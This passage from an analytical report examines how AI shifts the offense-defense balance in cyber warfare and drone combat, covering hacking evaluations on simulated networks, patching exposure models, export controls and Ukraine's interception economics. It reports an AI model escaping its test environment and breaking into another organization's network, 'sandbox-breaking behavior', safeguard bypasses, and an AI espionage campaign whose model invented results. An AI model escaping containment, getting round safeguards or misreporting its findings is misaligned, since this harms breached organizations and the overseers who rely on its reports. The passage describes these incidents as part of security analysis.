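| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did better than attackers when any patch counted as a success, but they lost that lead when they also had to keep their services running, because many defenders broke something or failed to keep the machine available. This supports Withers's point about reliability. The difference between 13 and 11 is far too small to show that attackers had the advantage.

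The last row needs careful interpretation. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those met the full standard for defense, which required both a patch and uninterrupted service. Defenders also started with complete control of their machines and knew that an attack was coming, while attackers had only an address and 15 minutes. In practice, an intruder could take much longer and a defender would have far more than one machine to protect.

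### Attacks on simulated networks

Evidence about whole attacks comes mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes tests of a model Anthropic announced that month. Mythos completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

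Performance on long sequences like this can jump suddenly as models improve. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot retry, it completes all 32 steps in about 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is about 72%. Real models can retry, but the calculation helps explain why a somewhat better model may usually succeed at a task that earlier models usually failed.

Progress since April has been quick. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which it had never done in the first tests. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could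 complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The testers had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave it a head start.

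No security team was watching the network either, which may matter more. Suppose a team had a 10% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of 32 steps. Even an intruder that never made a mistake would then finish only about 3% of the time. The odds might be higher in practice, because a fast attack might give the team fewer chances and an intruder that avoided notice once might keep doing so, but even modest detection could greatly reduce the intruder's success. The $50 also covers only the attacker's spending. To calculate the balance, testers would have to give a defender the same model and measure how much it spent to keep the attacker out.

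Real software remains harder than these networks. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on software and hardware with no planted flaws. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category. OpenAI's previous model had solved 14% to 17% of the challenges in each of the other three categories.

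The tests also show how quickly rivals can catch up. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. By April 30, the institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable, and anyone could already use that model (Willison, 2026). The Decoder reports that both models averaged about 22 steps on The Last Ones. Counting from the announcement, the lead lasted about three weeks. Anthropic had the model before then, so its real lead was longer.

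### The cryptography finding of December 2026

A discovery about encryption also tested whether a lead in AI is exclusive. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, users cannot remove these weaknesses by patching one program. They have to switch to different methods, such as the post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The findings do not affect those standards.

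The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. On December 2, the government urged a faster switch to the new standards, and eight large technology companies backed the switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

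Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. A commenter quoted by Willison (2026) argued that this was about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because engineers were still choosing new standards and could discard unsound ones.

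Two companies found the weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that such a discovery is hard to monopolize. Other developers with similar models could presumably make it too. But the companies have not revealed exactly how far apart the discoveries were, and being the only one to know of such weaknesses for even a few months could be valuable. The case is also a biased sample, because the public learns only of discoveries that somebody chose to disclose. An intelligence agency that wanted to exploit a weakness would keep quiet about it.

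As far as is known, only two companies, the US government and the people they briefed knew about the weaknesses for a while. There is no sign that any of them used this knowledge to spy, and the government's public response was to strengthen defenses. A less scrupulous group could have tried to use the weaknesses to read its rivals' messages while those rivals still trusted their encryption.

Switching to new encryption protects future messages, but anyone who has copies of old ones can keep trying to decrypt them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. Even a short lead in codebreaking could therefore yield secrets for years.

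### What a lead in hacking could achieve

Of the ways a state could use a lead in hacking to dominate all others, spying has the most evidence behind it. Withers describes a large Chinese program that steals intellectual property and spies on other countries, and AI has begun to do such work with little human help. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US defense contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, cites a 2025 Anthropic report of a large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen also describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's network.

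AI models are worth stealing. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can keep using them after the victim has secured its systems. Theft could help a second-placed state more than the leader, because the leader has the best model to steal. It would then reduce the concentration of power, unless the thief combined the stolen model with other advantages, such as more computing power.

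There is also good evidence that hackers can cause temporary disruption. Withers cites attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 that cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people. In 2017, the malware NotPetya hit Ukrainian businesses and then spread worldwide, causing more than $10 billion in damage. Yet Ukraine kept functioning as a state through these attacks. US intelligence agencies have confirmed that Chinese hackers have extensively compromised American infrastructure, and think the hackers are preparing to disrupt it in a crisis.

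Evidence for lasting control is much weaker. Lohn notes that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible. The propositions Healey and colleagues collected include claims that superiority in cyberspace is fleeting and that attackers' capabilities are transitory. An attack alerts the victim, who can then disconnect machines, repair flaws and rebuild. To control a rival through its computers, an attacker would have to keep succeeding despite these responses.

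An attacker trying to disable a rival state would also need to succeed in many places at once. If it had to break into 20 separate systems and had a 90% chance with each, it would get into all 20 only about 12% of the time. The odds improve if the systems share software with the same flaw, because a single zero-day might then open all of them. A state can therefore gain some protection by using different software in different systems.

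The historical evidence comes mostly from attacks that people planned and carried out, and AI that did this work in hours might achieve more. A brief disruption could also be enough if the attacker took advantage of it. An army might need to disable its enemy's radar for only one night, and a group seizing power at home might need to disable military AI systems for only a few hours. Whether the attacker could keep what it took would then depend on the offense-defense balance in the fighting that followed.

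## Why attackers often adopt AI before defenders do

An attacker and a defender can have the same AI model and still get unequal results, because one of them may start using it months before the other. A criminal can use a new model against his targets the day it comes out, while a hospital has to buy a defensive tool, test it, and get someone to agree to let it change the systems its doctors depend on. This difference in how quickly attackers and defenders start using the same capability is an adoption asymmetry.

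### Why defenders move more slowly

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers often adopt AI before defenders do ("agentic" AI carries out a series of actions by itself). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker who writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) learns whether it works by running it, and can try again if it fails. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon thinks automated tools do well with such a clear signal.

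Defenders seldom get such a signal. A firewall rule that has blocked nothing may be working perfectly, or perhaps nobody has tried to get past it. Withers argues that mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers, because defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense that does the same damage, except that they can berate the defender.

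Much of defenders' delay comes from problems that a better AI model doesn't solve. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of these from Chismon's post, such as finding the money to replace an old server and persuading whoever runs a system to allow time for patching.

The contrast is less sharp for some kinds of attack, such as espionage. An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit ran, but has more trouble telling whether a stolen document matters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The AI exaggerated its findings and invented results, so its operators had to check them by hand. They got into only a few of roughly thirty targets.

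Some defensive work also has a clear signal of success. A software maker can check whether a patched program still fails on the input that exposed the flaw, and whether it passes its other tests. Software makers can therefore automate more of their defense than the organizations that run their products can. Chismon suggests that those organizations start with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC would judge riskier automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

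Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, was more optimistic in a Computer Weekly interview, *Ciaran Martin* (2025). Both sides scan for flaws, attackers to exploit them and defenders to fix them, and he thought this had to favor defenders on the whole, though he said it was too early to tell who had the advantage. His optimism is compatible with Chismon's warning if defenders are good at finding flaws but slow to fix them.

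### How delay turns into exposure

A simple model shows what slow patching costs. Suppose a software maker releases a fix, attackers have a working exploit t days later, and users patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h days. The share still exposed when the exploit appears is

2^(−t/h)

The numbers below are illustrations and do not come from measurements:

| Half of remaining systems patched every | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 2 days | Exploit after 6 hours |
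|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 7 days | 5% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 day | almost none | 25% | 84% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need from 30 days to two, an organization that still patches weekly goes from fairly safe to mostly exposed. To get back to 25%, it would have to patch at the one-day rate.

Patching most of a network may not be enough, because an intruder may need only one unpatched machine. If a company starts with 1,000 unpatched machines, that number must halve about ten times before one is left. This takes 300 days at the slowest rate in the table and ten days at the fastest.

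Attackers can sometimes learn of a flaw from its fix before the fix reaches users, because the developers of an open-source program may publish a repair in its code before they ship the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an AI model anyone can download could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Until the update ships, every user is exposed, including those who install updates promptly. The remedy is for the software maker to ship repairs sooner after publishing them.

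The model leaves out a lot. Owners may patch a famous flaw quickly and ignore an obscure one, and an exposed system may never be attacked.

### Organizations that nobody used to attack

Many organizations have been safe mainly because attackers had better uses for their time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. A British government survey cited in the paper found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

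Neglecting security may have been a reasonable bet. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers, more than a shortage of vulnerable targets, has limited the number of attacks. If breaking into a small firm takes $10,000 of skilled labor and the firm would pay $2,000 to get its files back, the attack loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defenses are no worse.

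Trailing-edge organizations are also poorly equipped to use AI themselves. A firm that cannot install the patches it already has gains little from a tool that finds more flaws. Murphy and Stone expect many such firms to invest only after an attack has hurt them. Their argument limits what we can infer from models in which both sides increase their effort, such as Garfinkel and Dafoe's, because these firms may not respond to the attacker at all.

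The effect on concentrated power depends largely on which organizations lag behind. Small organizations often include providers of critical infrastructure (Lohn, quoted in Murphy and Stone). An aggressor might find a rival's military command well defended but its water companies vulnerable. Disabling the water supply would hurt the rival and might weaken its will to resist, but would not by itself put the aggressor in charge.

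### What happened in 2026

The rapid improvement in AI hacking during 2026 suggests that attackers don't always adopt AI first, because the clearest early change was on the defensive side. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, reports that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic's Mythos model. In late September Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In polls by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos, Edelman (*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*) found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

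So software makers, at least, were early adopters. But these figures count the patches that companies issued, which protect users only once they install them. If flaws become public 3.5 times as fast, users have to patch 3.5 times as fast to keep their total exposure constant. In the model, that means halving the number of vulnerable systems every nine days instead of every 30. The polls asked individuals, who would not know about a spy inside a power company.

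After an initial calm, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks by late November. Martin reports that attackers were combining cheap open models with freely available hacking software, originally written to test an organization's own security. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission. The agency said that existing good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that they were easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier.

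*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. AI ran at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). The database counts published reports, so part of the increase in attacks may come from journalists and security firms paying more attention. The rise in the share that AI partly ran is harder to explain by greater attention, although investigators may also have become better at recognizing such attacks.

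Another wave of critical flaws became public in October, including PHP2Shell, named after the web programming language PHP. People began to speak of a "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the point when AI's risks to computer security started to become real.

The exposure model shows why such disclosures cause alarm, and why a week without a wave of attacks is hard to interpret. Suppose attackers have a working exploit five days after a fix comes out. At a 30-day half-life, 89% of systems would still be vulnerable, so ordinary patching could not explain the absence of a wave of attacks. Owners might have patched much faster than usual or taken their systems offline. Attackers might also have held back, or broken in undetected and waited.

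The people who respond to such emergencies were reportedly strained in October, which Lambert saw as "the system working." That is a fair reading of one emergency. But if AI keeps finding flaws, the same people could face an emergency every week, and they might not be able to keep up.

### A head start for defenders

AI developers can reverse the usual order by letting defenders use a new model first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos so they could repair their software. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan notes that a preview version reportedly helped find 271 flaws in Firefox alone.

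How long such a head start lasts depends on other developers. OpenAI released a comparable model within about three weeks, but a company that runs its own model can monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. It loses that control if it releases the model's weights, because anyone can then download and run the model. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a better measure of how long defenders have before everyone gets the capability.

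In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests and slightly older models, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag may be shorter across AI abilities in general. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3.

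The gap between open and closed models can be larger in the most dangerous skills than it is on average. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British-American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026. The model finished a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. On 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did in about twenty. But by early December the NCSC expected open models to match the newest closed ones at hacking during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

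In the exposure model, the value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. Suppose defenders receive fixes for every flaw the new model can find, and attackers get an equivalent model 200 days later. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, only about 1% are still vulnerable when the attackers get their model, compared with 46% if it halves every 180 days. Early access therefore helps most in organizations that already patched quickly, and slower organizations may waste much of it.

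### Who decides which defenders go first

Early access to a model also gives power to whoever chooses the recipients. Recipients can repair their systems while other organizations remain exposed to flaws that the recipients may know about. If an intelligence agency is among the recipients, it could use the model to break into the systems of those without access.

In June 2026, the United States showed how far a government could take such control. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that on June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a license before providing its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners working legally in the United States. The department reportedly acted because there was a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice,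 so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. Otherwise, Mythos went only to approved American institutions. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on July 1, with tighter safeguards. By November it had released newer versions of both (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

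The worldwide shutdown is over, but the export-control law that made it possible is still in place. Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems, and that a June 2026 executive order created a standing government review of models before release. They say that a country that loses access to the best AI while its adversaries keep theirs is like a trailing-edge organization, whose engineers may be excellent but still have worse tools than their attackers.

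Tuncdogan points out another risk besides losing access. A foreign AI provider defending a country's infrastructure would regularly process source code and system diagrams, so the provider's security and ownership would become matters of national security. He recommends that Britain use the best commercial tools for less sensitive work, and open-source or British-controlled systems for the rest. A British platform could also divide the work among several models so no single outside provider saw everything.

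Open-weight models therefore affect the distribution of power in two opposite ways. They give criminals cheap tools, but they also give weaker states a defense that nobody can switch off from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski warn, however, that China, which now leads in releasing these models, could restrict future ones. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that the spread of these models has already made it impossible to keep strong hacking abilities from malicious users. If he is right, strict limits on access would handicap law-abiding defenders more than they would stop attackers.

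Britain also plans to build a defense called Cyber Shield. Pairs of AI agents would protect government networks and critical infrastructure, with "red" agents looking for weaknesses and "blue" agents defending against attacks as they happen. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the organizations that own the systems would control the agents. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC has set no timeline.

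Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* quotes security practitioners who doubt that organizations with old equipment and slow patching could defend themselves at machine speed. If Cyber Shield worked, it would help these organizations most, because they could share defenses that few of them could build alone.

But a shared defense also gives people a reason to seize control of it. Cyber Shield's agents might also run national operations on the government's behalf, and its planned functions include blocking malicious internet domains across the country. Whoever controlled those functions could block an opposition website as easily as a criminal one. Leaving each owner in charge of its own agents reduces this danger, but it also keeps some of the local approvals that make defenders slow.

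### When the delay could help a first mover

Defenders have caught up with automated hacking before. Tuncdogan recalls that programs such as Metasploit alarmed people in the 2000s by making hacking easier, until defenders used them to test their own systems. He expects AI to follow the same course, with most of the danger during the transition. That is plausible for software such as browsers, whose makers can find flaws and send fixes to every user, but less so for old industrial controllers that their manufacturers no longer support, which may remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

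The transition may also have no clear end. If a stronger model appears every few months and finds flaws its predecessor missed, defenders could fix each new set of flaws and still always have some left to fix.

A secret lead is more useful than a public one to someone seeking power, because defenders know to prepare once a developer announces a new model. Defenders can't patch flaws they haven't found, so if a government or company keeps its model secret for six months, every vulnerable system may still be vulnerable when that period ends, even if its owner normally patches quickly. The attack itself could then take only hours. The main protection is that rivals with their own advanced models may find the same flaws, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with the weaknesses in cryptography.

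Most governments are also less free to risk failure than Chismon's attacker. A criminal can move on after a failed break-in, but a failed attack on a nuclear-armed rival's military networks could start a war, and someone would have to answer for that too. A small group acting secretly inside a company or its own government would have fewer approvals to wait for.

Defenders can also make a long delay less dangerous by limiting what an intruder can do. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) advises organizations to assume that attackers will get in, keep high-risk systems off the internet where possible, watch for suspicious behavior and plan how to respond. A power station that its staff can run by hand may keep supplying electricity even if its computers have gone unpatched for a year.

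## Drones and autonomous weapons on the battlefield

Armies at war adopt new defenses faster than hospitals and water companies do. Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly countered each other's new weapons within months. Their war is now the best evidence on how cheap, partly automated weapons change the offense-defense balance. It has become harder to take ground and easier to destroy targets far behind the front. But people still pilot many of the drones, so the war is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI.

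### What AI changes in a local fight

Drones send back more video than people can watch, but image-recognition models can pick out the vehicles and soldiers in it. This does not take the most advanced AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. At the front, better detection mostly helps defenders, because they can stay under cover while attackers have to move. But it helps attackers against targets that cannot hide, such as warships. The paper also describes a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to recognize the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

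The army then has to choose which of the detected targets to attack. This matters most to a defender facing a large raid, because some of the incoming drones may be decoys. Suppose 50 armed drones and 50 decoys approach a city that has 60 interceptors, each with a 60% chance of a hit. If the defender cannot tell them apart, about 30 interceptors go after armed drones and destroy 18. If it can tell them apart and has time to fire again at drones it missed, it destroys 36. Attackers gain when they confuse the software that makes these choices. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site summarizing reporting by The Economist, says Russia has experimented with swarm tactics that break existing targeting algorithms.

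Most drones need a radio link to a pilot or a satellite signal to navigate, and an enemy can jam either one. A drone that recognizes its target through its own camera can finish the attack even if both are jammed. At the front, this again tends to help defenders, because advancing troops rely on jammers for protection. Over cities, it helps attackers. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that one of Ukraine's cheap defenses is to send drones off course with false satellite signals. This defense would not work on a drone that steered by sight.

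Interceptor drones have the same weakness. FPRI (2026), another American think tank, describes Ukrainian models that a pilot steers through video goggles or from a ground station. In October, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that trouble with Starlink, a commercial satellite network, threatened Ukraine's progress against faster Russian drones. Interceptors that could finish the chase without a pilot would make the defense less dependent on Starlink.

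Coordination among machines could let one person direct many of them. According to CNAS (2024), people still piloted most drones on both sides in February 2024, few drones shared a network, and their effects were mostly local. A coordinated group could hit one weak point from several directions at once, which favors an attacker who picks the time and place. Defenders could use coordination to cover a whole area without sending multiple interceptors after the same intruder. Either side loses the benefit if jamming cuts the links between its machines.

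Machines can replace soldiers, which helps Ukraine because it has fewer people than Russia. *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) quotes a slogan that robots and drones go into battle first. Ukraine's drone units are a small fraction of its army, but the Kyiv Independent reports that their commander told The Economist they had killed or disabled at least 8,776 more Russian soldiers over the winter than Moscow had recruited.

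So far drones have helped the defender, but they could help attackers more in the long run. Russia has to recruit people to replace its losses, which limits its offensive. A state whose robots could take and hold ground would need factories instead of recruits, and its leaders would have fewer deaths to explain at home. In 2026 Russia still relied mainly on soldiers on foot.

### What it costs to stop a drone

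The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what the attacker paid for that weapon. A high ratio favors the attacker. If each shot has a probability p of success, a kill takes 1/p shots on average, so

cost-exchange ratio = price of a shot / (p × price of the attacking weapon)

Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to a target and explodes. The defense news site C4ISRNET (2026) puts its cost at as little as $35,000. A missile for the American Patriot system costs over $3 million and one for NASAMS, a shorter-range system, about $1 million. An interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and succeeds more than 60% of the time, so a kill takes at most about 1.7 of them. The table assumes one or two missiles per kill:

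| Defense | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1 | $3 million | 86:1 |
| Patriot | 2 | $6 million | 171:1 |
| NASAMS | 1 | $1 million | 29:1 |
| NASAMS | 2 | $2 million | 57:1 |
| Interceptor drone | 1.7 | $5,000 to $8,300 | 0.14:1 to 0.24:1 |

Guns can be cheap too, but they only protect what is near them. If a heavy machine gun's ammunition cost $10 a round (an assumed price), the crew could fire 3,500 rounds before spending as much as the Shahed cost.

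The ratio matters a great deal to Ukraine, whose military budget is less than half of Russia's, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Ukraine cannot match Russia dollar for dollar, but it can afford to spend 24 cents for every dollar Russia spends. Even if six out of every seven $5,000 interceptors missed, shooting down a Shahed would cost no more than the Shahed itself.

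These figures make interceptors look somewhat cheaper than they are, because they leave out radars, crews and launch sites. Published costs per interception also often ignore misses, according to Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone*. Costs depend on the target too. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, reports that stopping one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon.

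Shooting down a drone with a missile that costs far more can still make sense. A $3 million missile is worth its price if it saves a $300 million power station, at least until the missiles run out. Russia has counted on them running out and, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, has often accepted losing more than 75% of its drones to wear down Ukraine's air defenses.

An attacker also cares about the cost of each drone that gets through, which is the drone's price divided by the share that the defender misses. For a $35,000 Shahed, this cost is $140,000 if the defender stops 75% and $350,000 if it stops 90%. At 99% it reaches $3.5 million, about the price of a Patriot missile. The last few percentage points of interception therefore raise the attacker's costs more than all the earlier ones.

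### Why taking ground became harder

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated that drones caused 70% to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). The bureau thought this made a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely. Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers 'record' soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026) reports a higher figure from Ukraine, which attributed 96% of the 35,351 Russian casualties it counted in March to drones. Ukraine's defense minister said the military had video of each strike. Counting from video probably exaggerates the drones' share, because drones film their own attacks and artillery shells do not.

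Russia's advance slowed sharply over the same period. The figures below come from DeepState, a Ukrainian project that tracks the front line, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. They use different methods, and the ISW figures subtract land that Ukraine retook:

| Month | Russian gain in square kilometers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 peak | 450 to 550 | DeepState |
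| December 2025 | 445 | DeepState |
| April 2026 | 160 | DeepState |
| July 2026 | 27 | DeepState |
| October 2026 | −27 | ISW |
| November 2026 | under 20 | ISW |

Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* (2026) gives the DeepState figures, and estimates that Russia lost 85 people for each square kilometer in 2025 and 290 in 2026. The rate was even higher in November. Saillofest's *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (2026) reports that Russia took or consolidated 196 square kilometers that month and suffered over 68,000 casualties, or about 350 per square kilometer. Counting only the net gain, the rate was more than 3,400. The casualty figures come from Ukraine, which has reason to exaggerate them, but even half as many casualties would be extraordinary for so little ground. By another count, in Костенко's *ЗСУ вдалося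 відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026), Russia lost territory overall in November.

Drones do not fully explain the pace of Russia's advance. They already caused most casualties in 2025, when Russia took 31% to 34% more territory than in 2024. Euromaidan Press attributes the faster advance to a switch from massed assaults to infiltration by groups of two to six soldiers. These groups walked 15 to 20 kilometers to their positions, and enough of them got past the drones for Russia to keep advancing.

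By late 2026 Russian infiltration was working less well. Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian analyst Konstantin Mashovets, who says Ukraine had become better at finding infiltrators and Russia had fewer soldiers to send. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) gives ISW's assessment that Russia was recruiting fewer soldiers than it was losing. A Ukrainian drone operator told Radio Svoboda that recruits were also much worse trained than before, but that a new mobilization could speed up the advance because "You can't keep track of everyone." The defensive advantage therefore depends on finding nearly everyone who crosses, and more attackers or better cover could weaken it.

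### Why striking far behind the front became easier

An attacker can destroy a refinery without having to hold it afterward, so a drone attack can succeed even if it loses nine drones out of ten, a loss rate at which an infantry unit has usually failed. Long-range drones have made such attacks cheap enough to repeat every night. Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026) reports about 55,000 Russian drone launches in 2025.

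For a few months, the defense also seemed to be winning against Russia's Shahed drones. By early 2026, Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security, and in February these interceptors accounted for about 70% of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 90%, which cut the share of drones getting through by about half.

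Russia answered with jet-powered drones that fly at 400 to 500 kilometers per hour, while one of Ukraine's main interceptors reached about 350. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) count about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and find that Ukraine began intercepting a smaller share of Russian drones as a result. They say Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate the change.

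Ukraine partly caught up. At the end of September its air force reported shooting down or jamming a record 84% of jet drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine stopped 77% of jet drones and 91% of other drones in a week of late November. That week, 255 jet drones and about 70 others got through. Jet drones made up about three-fifths of the drones launched and nearly four-fifths of those that got through. Russia plans to make up to 3,000 jet drones a month, according to УНН's *Україна перехоплює до 99% російських ударних дронів, але ворог готує нову загрозу* (2026).

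Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and late November. Using cheap interceptors on other targets saves expensive ones for these missiles, which still require them.

On December 1, while Russian ground forces were barely advancing, Russian drones and missiles attacked bridges across the Dnipro in Kyiv and other cities. A Ukrainian military adviser said Kyiv's two halves had no transportation links for several hours. Ukraine has also struck far behind the front, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The war across Russia* (2025) reports that Ukrainian attacks had cut Russian oil refining by 10% by October 2025. Neither campaign has forced the other side to surrender.

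### The argument over a drone revolution

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) rejected three predictions that many commentators had made before 2022: that small drones would favor attackers by slipping past radar, that low prices would let weak states and armed groups fight strong ones, and that precise strikes from a distance would make close combat unnecessary. They argued that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s, and that drones are part of the same contest, because an air force that cannot hide its aircraft loses them whether or not they have pilots.

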